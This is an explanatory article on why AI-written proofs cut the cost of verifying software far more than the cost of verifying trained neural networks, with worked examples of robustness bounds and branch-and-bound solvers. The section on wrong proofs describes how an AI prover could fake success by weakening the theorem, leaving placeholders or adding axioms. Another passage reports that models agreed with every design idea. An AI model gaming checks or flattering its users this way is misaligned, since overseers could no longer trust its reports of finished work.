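# Why cheaper proof writing does little for verifying neural networks themselves

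## How does verifying a neural network differ from proving a program correct?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property for every input it may receive, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. For decades, few software engineers used it, mostly because the proofs took highly trained people a very long time to write. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) expects that to change now that AI systems can write proofs. Researchers also apply formal verification to trained neural networks, the kind of function behind image classifiers and chatbots. People have written proofs about programs by hand, but solvers find proofs about neural networks automatically, so AI proof writing may save a lot of work for programs and very little for neural networks.

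### Proving a program correct

A verification project needs a specification, the precise statement of what someone wants to prove. For a sorting routine, it might be that the output contains exactly the items of the input, in ascending order. Someone then has to show that the code always satisfies the specification. For demanding properties of real software, people do this in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq in which they write both the specification and the proof in a formal language. The user types a command, the assistant applies it and shows what remains to prove, and this repeats until nothing remains. The assistant rejects any step that does not follow by the rules of logic, so nobody has to trust the proof's author, whether that is a person or an AI system.

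The usual example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that runs with full access to the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved its functional correctness in *seL4*, meaning that the C code always behaves as the specification prescribes. They worked with three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each system call does, an executable specification that adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code itself. One proof links the executable specification to the abstract one, and another links the C code to the executable specification.

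Much of the effort went into invariants, statements that must stay true whatever the kernel does. A simple one is that the idle thread, and no other thread, is always in the idle state. The team had to think of more than 150 such statements and prove that every kernel operation preserves them. Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, a later account of the project, that automated methods could not discover proofs of this size and depth by themselves, and that even fully automatic provers needed invariants or careful settings from their users. This human work of writing and maintaining machine-checked proofs about software is called proof engineering.

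*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reprints a typical small piece of the seL4 proof. It is a theorem about capabilities, the tokens seL4 uses to control access. If the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers (references to objects that no longer exist), swapping two valid capabilities does not create any. The human proof has three steps. It unfolds the definition of the swap, then repeatedly applies a command that works out what must hold before each instruction. The proof is short only because specialists had already proved the lemmas it uses, and seL4 contains around 20,000 theorems and lemmas.

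The effort figures need some care, since later accounts disagree. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler. Klein and Elphinstone's team counted about 110,000 lines of Isabelle for the proof between the two specifications and 55,000 for the proof about the C code, and 200,000 once they included the framework, the libraries and some generated proofs. Kleppmann uses the larger total; He and colleagues write "over 100K". Both fit the original count, depending on what one includes. (The group's own statistics page, Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, describes all 200,000 lines as manually written, which sits badly with the generated proofs in the paper's total.)

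The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into reusable language frameworks, tools and libraries, and 11 into seL4 itself. The abstract specification took about 4 person-months, and designing and coding the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof about the C code uncovered 144 defects, after testing and student projects had found 16. By 2022, the proofs had grown to more than a million lines and covered further properties and several processor architectures, according to Andronick's *The seL4 Verification Journey*.

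### Asking a question about a network

A neural network is also a program, so software verifiers can be run on its code, but that code consists mainly of loops that multiply and add. A classifier's quality depends on its weights, which are set by training, so no engineer chose them for a reason that could serve as an invariant. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) measured how well automatic software verifiers handle such code. They did best on separate components, such as a single layer. On whole networks, they solved a single-digit percentage of the problems, and networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the upper limit of what they could handle.

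Researchers therefore built neural network verifiers, solvers that decide automatically whether a given network has a given property. The simplest networks these verifiers handle are feed-forward ReLU networks, which pass a list of numbers x through layers in order. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b, giving z = Wx + b. It then applies ReLU(t) = max(0, t) to each entry of z, which replaces negative entries with zero. The final layer usually omits the ReLU and outputs one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

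Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give an example small enough to compute by hand, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and scores y₁ and y₂:

- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For the input (1, 0), this gives z₁ = z₂ = 1, then z₃ = 4 and z₄ = 1, then y₁ = 4 and y₂ = −9, so the network outputs class 1.

A verification query asks about a whole region of inputs at once. It consists of the network, an input region and an output condition, and the question is whether every input in the region gives an output that meets the condition. The property that researchers study most in image classification is local robustness: no input within a stated distance of a given input changes the network's answer. Let x₀ be the given input, k the class the network assigns to it, and fᵢ(x) the score of class i. Local robustness with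 radius ε is then the statement

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε: fₖ(x) − fᵢ(x) > 0 for all i ≠ k.

The condition ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε means that no coordinate, such as a pixel value in an image, changes by more than ε. This version of robustness, with its strictly positive margin, follows *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026). Kwiatkowska and Zhang ask instead that the answer equal the true label. The difference matters when the network misclassifies the original image, because giving the same wrong answer for every allowed change can satisfy the first definition but not the second.

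In the small network above, with x₀ = (1, 0) and ε = 0.5, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are never negative within the square, so the first two ReLUs change nothing and z₁ + 3z₂ = 4x₁ − 2x₂, which is at least 1. The margin y₁ − y₂ = 3z₃ + z₄ is therefore at least 3, and the property holds. With ε = 1, the region also contains the point (0, 0), which is a counterexample because both scores are zero there and the margin is not positive. A real network has far too many ReLUs to do this algebra by hand, and the solver has to account for every combination of ReLUs being on or off.

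The field's annual contest, VNN-COMP, sets a time limit for each query. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules. A tool can answer that the property holds or produce a counterexample. It earns 10 points if it is correct and loses 150 if it is wrong, so guessing lowers its expected score. It earns zero points if it runs out of time, gives up or crashes.

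That penalty protects soundness, which means that a verifier never claims a property holds when it does not. A verifier is complete if it settles every query given enough time. Incomplete verifiers replace the network's exact behaviour with a simpler enclosure, which is quicker to compute but may be too loose to settle the query. Complete verifiers keep searching, but the search grows exponentially in the worst case, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), so they can still time out.

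### Who does the work

| Item | Program (seL4) | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | People, about 4 person-months | People, who choose the input region and output condition |
| Modelling the system | People define the meaning of the programming language; a tool translates the code | Machines read the network from a file; people maintain the standards |
| Finding the proof | People, about 11 person-years, with machine help | Machines, up to a time limit |
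| Checking the result | Machines | Machines re-run counterexamples; a "holds" answer normally rests on the solver |

People write the specification in both cases. For seL4 it ran to 4,900 lines of Isabelle, and the first proof required some 300 changes to it, about half of them connected with bugs in the design or algorithms. A robustness query looks trivial by comparison, but someone still has to decide which region and radius matter. Writing the query also involves clerical work. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that VNN-LIB, the standard language for queries, only supports questions of the form "is there an input such that...". To prove that no nearby image changes the answer, the person writing the query has to negate the claim and ask for a nearby image that does.

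Modelling took a lot of human work for seL4. The team had to give an exact mathematical meaning to a large subset of C before they could prove anything about C code, and they still assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. A trained network is already close to a mathematical formula, and verifiers read it from a file in the common ONNX format. But ONNX has no formal semantics (an official mathematical definition of what a file means). *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) works around this by defining the query language relative to whatever meaning one supplies for the network format. Rounding is another problem, because many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers while networks run on finite-precision arithmetic. People have to settle these issues, but mostly once for the whole field rather than for each network.

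Finding the proof takes skilled labour for a program and computing time for a neural network. The 11 person-years for seL4 were spent on this labour, and changes to the code required more of it. When the team added one feature that altered less than 5% of the code base, re-verification took about a person-year. Nobody writes the steps of a network proof by hand. Instead, a solver searches for the proof within a time limit. In VNN-COMP, the time limits for one benchmark, a set of related queries, may add up to at most six hours. After the network is retrained, someone runs the solver again.

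The six hours and the 11 person-years are not directly comparable, because the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel does at the level of C, while a typical benchmark might cover robustness around 100 images. People also spent years writing the solvers, which corresponds roughly to the 9 person-years that the seL4 team put into reusable tools. But a solver can be used on many networks, and none of the work of writing it consists of proving something about a particular network.

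Checking a result takes little human time for either programs or networks, but the grounds for trusting it differ. *Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks* (2019) contrasts a complex proof that a simple procedure checks with a simple proof that a complex procedure checks. seL4 belongs to the first kind because Isabelle can export its proofs for a small independent checker. Most network verifiers belong to the second. Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on it, and the VNN-COMP organisers do. They have no such test for a result of "holds", which they accept unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A bug in the solver could therefore go unnoticed unless the solver also produces a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate program can check.

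How much free proof labour would save depends on its share of the whole bill. The following calculation is illustrative, and its shares are assumptions. Suppose a fraction p of a project's cost is proof labour. If that labour becomes free and everything else stays the same, the remaining cost is 1 − p, and the project becomes 1/(1 − p) times cheaper:

- with p = 80%, the gain is 1/0.20 = 5 times;
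- with p = 5%, the gain is 1/0.95, or about 1.05 times.

The larger share is realistic for software. Klein and Elphinstone's team estimated that proof would take 6 of the 8 person-years needed for a similar kernel, or 75%, which would give a gain of 4. The 5% share represents a network project in which people write only some supporting argument by hand and the solver does the rest. If AI made proof labour ten times cheaper instead of free, the gain would drop from 5 to about 3.6 for the larger share and would still be about 1.05 for the 5% share. This calculation assumes that the method stays the same, so it would mislead if cheap labour produced a much better solver or a way around the solver's search.

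## What have AI provers made cheaper?

An AI prover is an AI system that writes proofs for a proof assistant to check. Many recent ones are general language models, the same kind that writes code, that can edit files and run the proof assistant. Since late 2025, they have made a large part of the work of writing proofs about software much cheaper. The size of that part depends on the project and on whether it is measured in theorems or lines of proof.

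### How the loop works

Xu and Odersky (2026), in *Agentic Proof Automation*, used off-the-shelf models to prove in Lean that a type system correctly tracks which resources a program may use. A person writes the definitions, states a theorem and leaves its proof empty. The AI prover searches the project for related definitions and lemmas, writes an attempt into the file and runs Lean. If Lean rejects the attempt, it returns an error message with the line number and, for example, the type of object it expected there. The prover uses the message to revise the proof and runs Lean again, repeating this until Lean accepts the proof or the prover reports that it is stuck.

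One of their theorems connects two descriptions of how a program runs, one giving its final result and the other giving each step. It states that taking a step does not change what the program finally produces. The AI prover was told only to prove this theorem and got no help after that. It used induction, with one case for each kind of expression. It first settled the easy cases (a finished value cannot take another step, so there is nothing to prove) and left placeholders in the others. It then filled these in, editing the proof 23 times and running Lean 18 times. The first 17 runs returned errors, and on the 18th Lean accepted a 240-line proof.

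He et al. run the loop one proof step at a time in their system for writing seL4 proofs. A small model they trained on existing seL4 proofs suggests 128 possible next steps for a proof state (the list of what remains to prove), and Isabelle tries each one. The system repairs some of the rejected steps, drops any state that has a counterexample, and continues from the most promising state left. For one theorem about overflow in machine arithmetic, the model suggested 8,445 steps. About 44% of them led to states the search had already reached, and about half of the remaining states were impossible to prove. Wrong guesses use computing time, but they don't make the final proof less certain.

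### Wrong proofs and wrong specifications

A wrong proof does no harm because the proof assistant rejects it. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) points out that nobody has to read an accepted proof, since only its existence matters once the statement is right. It notes two exceptions: someone may have to adapt the proof when the code changes, and a complicated proof can exhaust the checker's memory.

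An AI prover that can edit the file could appear to succeed without proving the intended theorem. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) lists the obvious ways to do this: weakening the theorem, leaving a placeholder in the proof, or adding an axiom that makes the claim trivial. The paper's system, EasyProver, built mostly at Amazon Web Services, cannot change the theorem, and a separate program rejects any proof that contains a placeholder or an axiom outside an approved list.

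A wrong specification triggers no error message. Suppose the specification for a sorting routine requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. Such mistakes are common even in small problems. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI provers to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming exercises with human-written Lean specifications. The audit found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the 161, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. Earlier automatic tests had flagged only 18.

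People can also leave part of a program out of the specification. Ten AI agents built the compression library lean-zip and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for data under a gigabyte. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent attacked the library with more than 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. However, it found that a 156-byte archive with a header listing exabytes of data makes the program run out of memory, because no theorems covered the code that reads archive headers. It also found a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime, which the proofs assume to be correct.

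### Kleppmann's prediction

On 8 December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. His main reason is that verification becomes worthwhile for many more programs if AI makes proofs much cheaper. For most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. Few companies would pay for proofs at seL4's rate of half a person-day of work per line of code.

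He also expects more demand for it. AI systems now write a lot of code that people would otherwise have to review, and he would rather have the AI system prove that its code is correct. He thinks language models suit this work even though they tend to make things up, because the proof checker catches any invented step.

Kleppmann wrote that experts still had to guide the process, and his forecast of full automation "in the next few years" is an extrapolation. He accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification, but he thinks writing one is far quicker than writing the proof by hand. In the seL4 project, the proof took many times as long as the abstract specification, which supports his view.

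### Results on software

According to *AlgoVeri* (2026), a verified program consists of an implementation, a specification and a proof. A success rate means little unless it is clear which of these the AI system had to write. Of the benchmarks compared in *P³* (2026), several require only the proof, others require code and proof, and only VERINA and CLEVER require all three. The best results are for proofs alone, so they are a good measure of proof labour but a poor measure of whole projects.

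*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 proof tasks from eight existing systems written in Rust, including an operating system, storage software and a memory allocator. The systems' developers had already verified them with Verus, a tool in which people write specifications and hints next to the code and an automatic solver fills in the rest of the reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, proved 94% of the tasks. Attempting them cost an average of $13.65 and took 15 minutes per task, or about $11,600 for the whole set. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, proved 17% with a comparable setup.

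Memorised proofs probably do not explain this result. The operating system's code was not public when the developers trained Opus 4.5, and the model still proved 93% of the tasks from it. In a separate test, AI systems completed 33 operating-system proofs that human experts had not yet finished. But people had written the specifications, on average 498 lines per task.

Results on some benchmarks have improved very quickly. The VERINA paper reported a best proof rate of 4.9% in 2025. In October 2026, Ganguly and colleagues reported that EasyProver had settled all 189 VERINA tasks, either by proving the statement or by proving it false. It also settled 597 of the 600 tasks in NTP4VC, a set of logical statements taken from existing verification projects. It proved 588 of them and refuted 9, while earlier provers had reached 3% at best. EasyProver uses an unmodified commercial model, Anthropic's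 Fable 5. Ganguly and colleagues did not test the model without their software, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the software.

For a harder test, AI systems wrote Rust solutions to programming puzzles, translated them into Lean and stated properties of the result. Proofs about this code have to deal with details that textbook versions leave out, such as integers that overflow and list positions that may not exist. EasyProver proved 52.7% of 2,000 such statements, with 30 minutes for each. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts, which set out what a function requires and guarantees. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since an AI system wrote them, but EasyProver did not refute them either.

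The system built by He and colleagues proved 77.6% of the seL4 theorems in their test, but the human proofs of those theorems contain only 36.2% of the proof lines. Most of its successful proofs were short, and it proved only about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines. It proved 58% of the theorems within ten minutes, although successful proofs took 139 minutes on average. With a commercial model in place of their own, the search cost about $4.10 per theorem. In the failed theorems they examined, 61% of the errors came from steps naming lemmas, methods or constants that did not exist.

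They also estimate that the system saves 79.8% of human proof-writing effort, based on a simulation that gives the system the first part of a human proof and counts the rest as saved. The estimate weights every theorem equally, regardless of proof length, and 77.6 of the 79.8 percentage points come from theorems that the system proved without any help. It overstates the savings, while the 36.2% figure understates them because it excludes partial help.

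If proof labour makes up 75% of a project's cost, as the seL4 team estimated for a similar kernel, removing 36.2% of that labour cuts the total cost by a factor of about 1.4, while removing 79.8% cuts it by a factor of about 2.5. Both estimates ignore the cost of computing. They also come from a system built on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so stronger models may well do better on seL4.

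AI agents have also produced whole verified systems. In 2025, *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* reported that the AutoRocq system had proved 12 lemmas about memory-management code in Linux. AI agents have since written a garbage collector for the OCaml language and an implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures web connections, each with more than 100,000 lines of code and proofs, according to *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by the team behind the programming language F*. The team says that the collector works as a drop-in replacement and that the TLS code exchanges data with existing software, but doesn't give the cost of either. AI has produced outputs of similar size in mathematics. The company Math, Inc. produced about 200,000 lines of Lean for proofs about sphere packing, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). OpenAI's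 Lean check of a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations took 17 hours, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*.

People still do a fair amount of work on such projects. Xu and Odersky divided theirs into 189 tasks. The AI provers completed 87% of them, and 16% needed human intervention. The researchers supplied the definitions, the theorems and often the plan of a proof. When they tried to discuss the design with the models, the models agreed with every idea and contributed none of their own. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, similarly reports that its author had to act as project manager. The F* team warns that agents can produce more than people can review, so someone has to design the system to keep the specification readable.

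Making proofs easier to write also does not guarantee that they can be combined. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* points out that researchers have dozens of incompatible mathematical definitions of the C language, so a proof based on one may not combine with a proof based on another.

### Why software suits the loop

Programmers build software from parts, such as functions, that they can describe separately. The rest of the program relies on what a function does, without depending on the details inside. Proofs can follow the same divisions, because once someone has proved a statement about a function, people can use it in later proofs without rereading the code.

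ImperialViolet gives a small example. The author wrote a decompressor for the Zstandard format, which uses a table to decode symbols. Each entry names a symbol and gives a range of possible next entries. For the decoder to work, the table must have the right size, each symbol must have the right number of entries, no entry may point outside the table, and for any symbol and any next entry, exactly one of the symbol's entries must lead there. The author could write these conditions down because the format's designers had intended them. Several language models then proved them in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They first had to rewrite the function that builds the table in a style that is easier to reason about. Software can be rewritten this way as long as the new code does the same job. The author doubts whether the approach will work as well on larger systems.

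AI provers succeed more often when they have reusable lemmas. In 460 of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the human proof used helper lemmas. When the researchers removed these, Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 92% to 87%, and that of the weaker Sonnet 4.5 fell from 71% to 57%. On the hardest project, which manages clusters of computers, Opus 4.5 proved only 41% of the tasks without the lemmas, at $96 per task. Opus 4.5 can evidently find many of the intermediate steps itself, but this costs more.

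EasyProver uses the same structure by starting copies of itself. Each copy works on one lemma or one approach and returns only what it found, so the main process does not have to read all the failed attempts. The hardest proofs took more than 300 copies. Dividing the work this way requires lemmas that make sense by themselves.

A failed proof about software can also reveal a flaw in its design. When Xu and Odersky added changeable memory to their language, the AI prover repaired most of the broken proofs but reported that one theorem could no longer be proved, because the new rules let a program read memory it had no permission to use. The researchers agreed and had the AI prover add the missing condition. The failure was informative because everyone knew what the permissions were for.

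### What a trained network lacks

A trained network offers an AI prover very little of this. The computer scientist Matthew Daggitt argued in a May 2025 talk that proving a property of a network in a proof assistant is infeasible. *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons: networks are massive, they have no meaningful subcomponents, and even writing down the property is painful.

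Their example is a car that has to stay on a road in a changing crosswind. The road extends 3 units to either side of the centre. The position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. A controller c takes the current sensor reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change in velocity. Working through the equations of motion gives

next position = c(x, y) + 2x − y + (effect of sensor errors) + (change in wind speed).

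The sensor errors contribute at most 0.75 and the wind at most 1. The car therefore stays within 3 units of the centre if

|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25.

The limit of 3.25 is the edge of the road plus the largest sensor error. This part of the proof uses induction over time and some algebra, which is routine for a proof assistant and, by now, for an AI prover.

The inequality about the controller remains to be proved. If a programmer chose c(x, y) = y − 2x, the expression would be exactly zero and the proof would take one line. A trained network may well satisfy the inequality, but no part of the network was designed to do so.

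Writing down the property is awkward because networks usually work on rescaled inputs. In the example, the readings become numbers x₀ and x₁ between 0 and 1, and y₀ is the network's output. To prove the inequality, a solver must rule out two conditions, one of which is 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75. That condition is correct, but hardly anyone would recognise it as a statement about a car.

Size is a weaker objection now than it was in May 2025, because AI agents have now written proofs of more than 100,000 lines. The lack of subcomponents is harder to overcome. An AI prover could state a lemma that a certain neuron never exceeds 0.3, and the proof assistant would check its proof. But the network's design doesn't show which of many thousands of such lemmas would help prove the inequality, unless researchers can find structure that training happened to produce. Retraining also changes the weights,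 which may make the lemma false.

Daggitt and colleagues deal with retraining by keeping the network out of the proof assistant. Their tool, Vehicle, sends the inequality to a neural network verifier and stores the answer with a digital fingerprint of the network. The proof assistant can then use the inequality in the proof about the car as long as the fingerprint matches.

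## How does a verifier prove a property of a network, and where does the time go?

To prove an inequality, such as the one about the car's controller, a neural network verifier tries to compute a guaranteed bound. For local robustness, this is a lower bound on the margin between the score of class k and the scores of the other classes, and it holds across the whole input region. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, either a counterexample exists or the bound is too loose, and the bound alone doesn't show which. The verifier then splits the problem into cases and computes a bound for each. Its running time is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the time per case.

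### Interval bounds

The fastest method is to calculate a lowest and a highest possible value for every neuron. The verifier starts with the ranges of the inputs and works forward through the layers. To get the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the lower end of each range with a positive weight and the upper end of each range with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the highest value, then applies ReLU to both results.

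Take Kwiatkowska and Zhang's small network again, with x₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5:

- x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between 0 and 2, and so do z₁ and z₂.
- z₁ + 3z₂ lies between 0 and 8, and so does z₃.
- −z₁ + 2z₂ lies between −2 and 4, so z₄ lies between 0 and 4.
- The margin, 3z₃ + z₄, lies between 0 and 28.

The property requires a margin above zero, so this calculation narrowly fails to prove it, although the true minimum is 3. The margin could be zero only if z₁ and z₂ were both zero, which would require x₁ ≤ 0, outside the region. The calculation doesn't rule this out because it uses a separate range for each neuron, without accounting for the fact that z₁ and z₂ depend on the same inputs.

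Verifiers still use intervals as a first pass because they take little compute. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes how its tool uses them to sort neurons into stable and unstable. A neuron is stable if its input keeps the same sign throughout the region. Its ReLU then either passes the input on unchanged or always outputs zero, so the verifier can treat it exactly. A neuron whose input can be negative or positive is unstable. In the small network only z₄ is unstable, and the difficulty of verification comes from neurons like it.

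### The triangle relaxation

Let x be the input of an unstable neuron, between l < 0 and u > 0, and let a = ReLU(x) be its output. The graph of a is a line with a bend at zero. Optimisation methods handle shapes with straight sides and no dents much better than bent lines, so the verifier replaces the graph with the smallest triangle that contains it:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The last inequality describes the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). The triangle contains every value the neuron can produce, so a property proved for the triangle also holds for the neuron. But it also contains values the neuron can never produce. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to −ul/(u − l). This upper limit is 0.5 when l = −1 and u = 1, and only 0.05 when l = −0.1 and u = 0.1. Verifiers therefore gain a lot from narrow ranges for the hidden neurons.

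With a triangle for every unstable neuron, finding the lowest possible margin becomes a linear program, which means minimising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves these reliably. However, every triangle needs values for l and u. The best values come from solving two more linear programs for each neuron, and a practical network may have millions of neurons.

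### Linear bound propagation

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids the linear programs by bounding each unstable neuron with only two lines. The upper line is the same as in the triangle. The lower line gives a ≥ αx, where the slope α is between 0 and 1. Any such slope gives a valid bound, because αx is at most x when x is positive and at most 0 when x is negative.

The verifier works backwards from the output. It writes the margin in terms of the last hidden layer and replaces each unstable neuron with one of its lines: the lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive, the upper line if it is negative. It then substitutes the formula for the previous layer and continues until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear expression that never exceeds the margin. The verifier can easily minimize this expression over a box of inputs by setting each input to whichever end of its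 range makes the expression smaller.

In the small network, z₁, z₂ and z₃ are stable, and z₃ equals 4x₁ − 2x₂. The input of z₄ is x₁ − 3x₂, which lies between −1 and 3. Replacing z₄ with its lower line gives

margin ≥ 3(4x₁ − 2x₂) + α(x₁ − 3x₂).

The right-hand side has its minimum, 3 − α, at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, so every slope α from 0 to 1 proves the property, and α = 0 gives the exact answer. The intervals failed on the same network because they discarded the shared inputs, whereas this calculation keeps them until the end.

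Standard CROWN sets the slopes α by a fixed rule. α-CROWN starts from those slopes and improves them in small steps by gradient descent, the method also used to train networks. According to LeCates and Wu, the whole backward calculation runs again at each step, and the tool keeps separate slopes for lower and upper bounds because the best values may differ. A badly chosen slope makes a bound looser, but the bound is still valid, apart from rounding errors.

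### An example that no slope can repair

Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let two separate neurons both compute ReLU(x). Call their outputs a and b, and let the network's output be a − b. The true output is always 0.

Intervals put a and b between 0 and 1, so they allow an output of 1. The triangles do better, but at x = 0 they allow a = 0.5 and b = 0, and hence an output of 0.5. With CROWN's lines, the bound is

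a − b ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side reaches 1, which is no better than the interval bound. The best slope, α = 0.5, gives a bound of 0.5 for every x. Gradient descent can find this slope but cannot improve on it, because the triangles allow no bound tighter than 0.5.

A single split on the sign of x fixes the problem. If x ≥ 0, both neurons output x, and if x < 0, both output 0, so the difference is 0 in either case.

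### Branch and bound

Branch and bound applies this kind of split systematically. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* sets out the standard procedure:

1. The verifier puts the original question in a queue.
2. It takes a case from the queue and computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the case is finished.
3. Otherwise it picks an undecided neuron and adds two cases to the queue, one where the neuron's input is at least zero and one where it is negative.
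4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty, which proves the property. If it reaches a case where every neuron is decided and the bound is still negative, the property is false.

The finished tree of cases is the proof, so no person has to write one. Every fork covers both possible signs of a neuron's input, and every branch ends in a calculation that shows a positive margin. Even if writing proofs took no effort, the verifier would still have to work through the same tree.

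The tree is usually far smaller than the number of possible combinations. A network with 512 ReLUs has up to 2⁵¹² combinations of on and off, but *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* reports a tree size of 163 for such a network in tests on handwritten digits. The tree size was 2,535 for a network with 1,024 ReLUs in four layers instead of two, and 877 for a network with 6,244 ReLUs tested on small colour photographs. Network size alone is therefore a poor guide to the number of cases, which also depends on how many neurons are unstable and how much each one affects the margin.

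Splitting only helps if the bound calculation makes use of the split. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that linear bound propagation deals with each neuron separately and may ignore the condition that defines a case. The two-neuron example shows how. Suppose the verifier wants to prove that a − b is never below −0.4, and it has reached the case x ≥ 0. Here a = x, but b still has its old upper line, so

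a − b ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2.

The last step minimises this over the original range from −1 to 1. The minimum is −1, at x = −1, a point outside the case.

β-CROWN, a method from 2021, builds the condition into the expression. Since x ≥ 0 in this case, subtracting βx for some β ≥ 0 can only make the right-hand side smaller, so the result is still a valid lower bound. The expression becomes (0.5 − β)x − 0.5, and with β = 0.5 the bound rises from −1 to −0.5. The verifier tunes β by gradient descent together with α. This spares it a linear program for each case, so it can process thousands of cases at once as matrix multiplications on a graphics processor, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* explains.

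A bound of −0.5 is still too low to prove that a − b is at least −0.4. The verifier computed the line for b when x could be anywhere between −1 and 1. If it also updates b's range to match the case, b becomes stable and equal to x, and the difference is exactly 0. Such updates take a lot of computation in a large network, and verifiers have usually skipped them.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP 2026, combines these methods. It can also split the input region itself into smaller boxes, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how it chooses the input whose split seems most likely to improve the bound. As the boxes shrink, the linear bounds become more accurate. This works well for controllers with a handful of inputs. For an image with 3,072 input values, halving every range just once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers normally split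 neurons there instead. For smaller networks, Ladner and colleagues note, α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming, an exact method that represents each unstable neuron's state with a variable that is either 0 or 1.

### How the number of cases explodes

Take k independent copies of the two-neuron example, each with its own input between −1 and 1, and add up their outputs. The sum is always 0. Suppose the verifier must prove that the sum is at most 0.4, using only neuron splits and triangles.

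If a case leaves even one copy unsplit, the triangles allow that copy to contribute 0.5, which is too much. Every finished case must therefore fix the signs of all k inputs. There are 2ᵏ combinations of signs, so the proof needs 2ᵏ cases, or 1,048,576 when k = 20.

On a set of small controllers, α,β-CROWN works through roughly a million cases per second. At that rate, 20 copies would take about a second, 40 copies nearly 13 days, and 50 copies about 36 years. A computer twice as fast would handle one more copy in the same time.

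A stronger relaxation that considers a and b together proves this toy case without any splits, because it includes the inequality a ≤ b, which limits each copy to 0. The property is trivial, so the 2ᵏ cases come from the method. But verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, so researchers don't expect any relaxation to prevent this kind of growth for every network.

### The convex relaxation barrier

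Neurons in a real network are seldom identical, but many depend on the same inputs and so rise and fall together. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied how much a verifier loses by relaxing each neuron separately. They showed that most of the fast methods of the time, including CROWN, were versions of one general method. The best possible version uses the full triangle for every unstable neuron, with the narrowest ranges that such triangles can give. Methods that used the problem's dual, an equivalent way of stating an optimisation problem, met the same limit. This limit, called the convex relaxation barrier, is the bound of 0.5 in the two-neuron example.

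They then measured how close to the truth the best version came. This meant solving linear programs for all the hidden neurons, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One of the networks recognised handwritten digits and had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Its developers had trained it to resist attacks that change each pixel by up to 0.1. The question was for what share of images such a change could make it give a wrong answer:

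- An attack succeeded on 15.9% of images.
- An exact solver, limited to an hour per problem, showed that the true share was between 16.3% and 34.4%.
- The best separate relaxation could only show that it was at most 61.6%.
- A fast approximation of that relaxation gave 71.3%.

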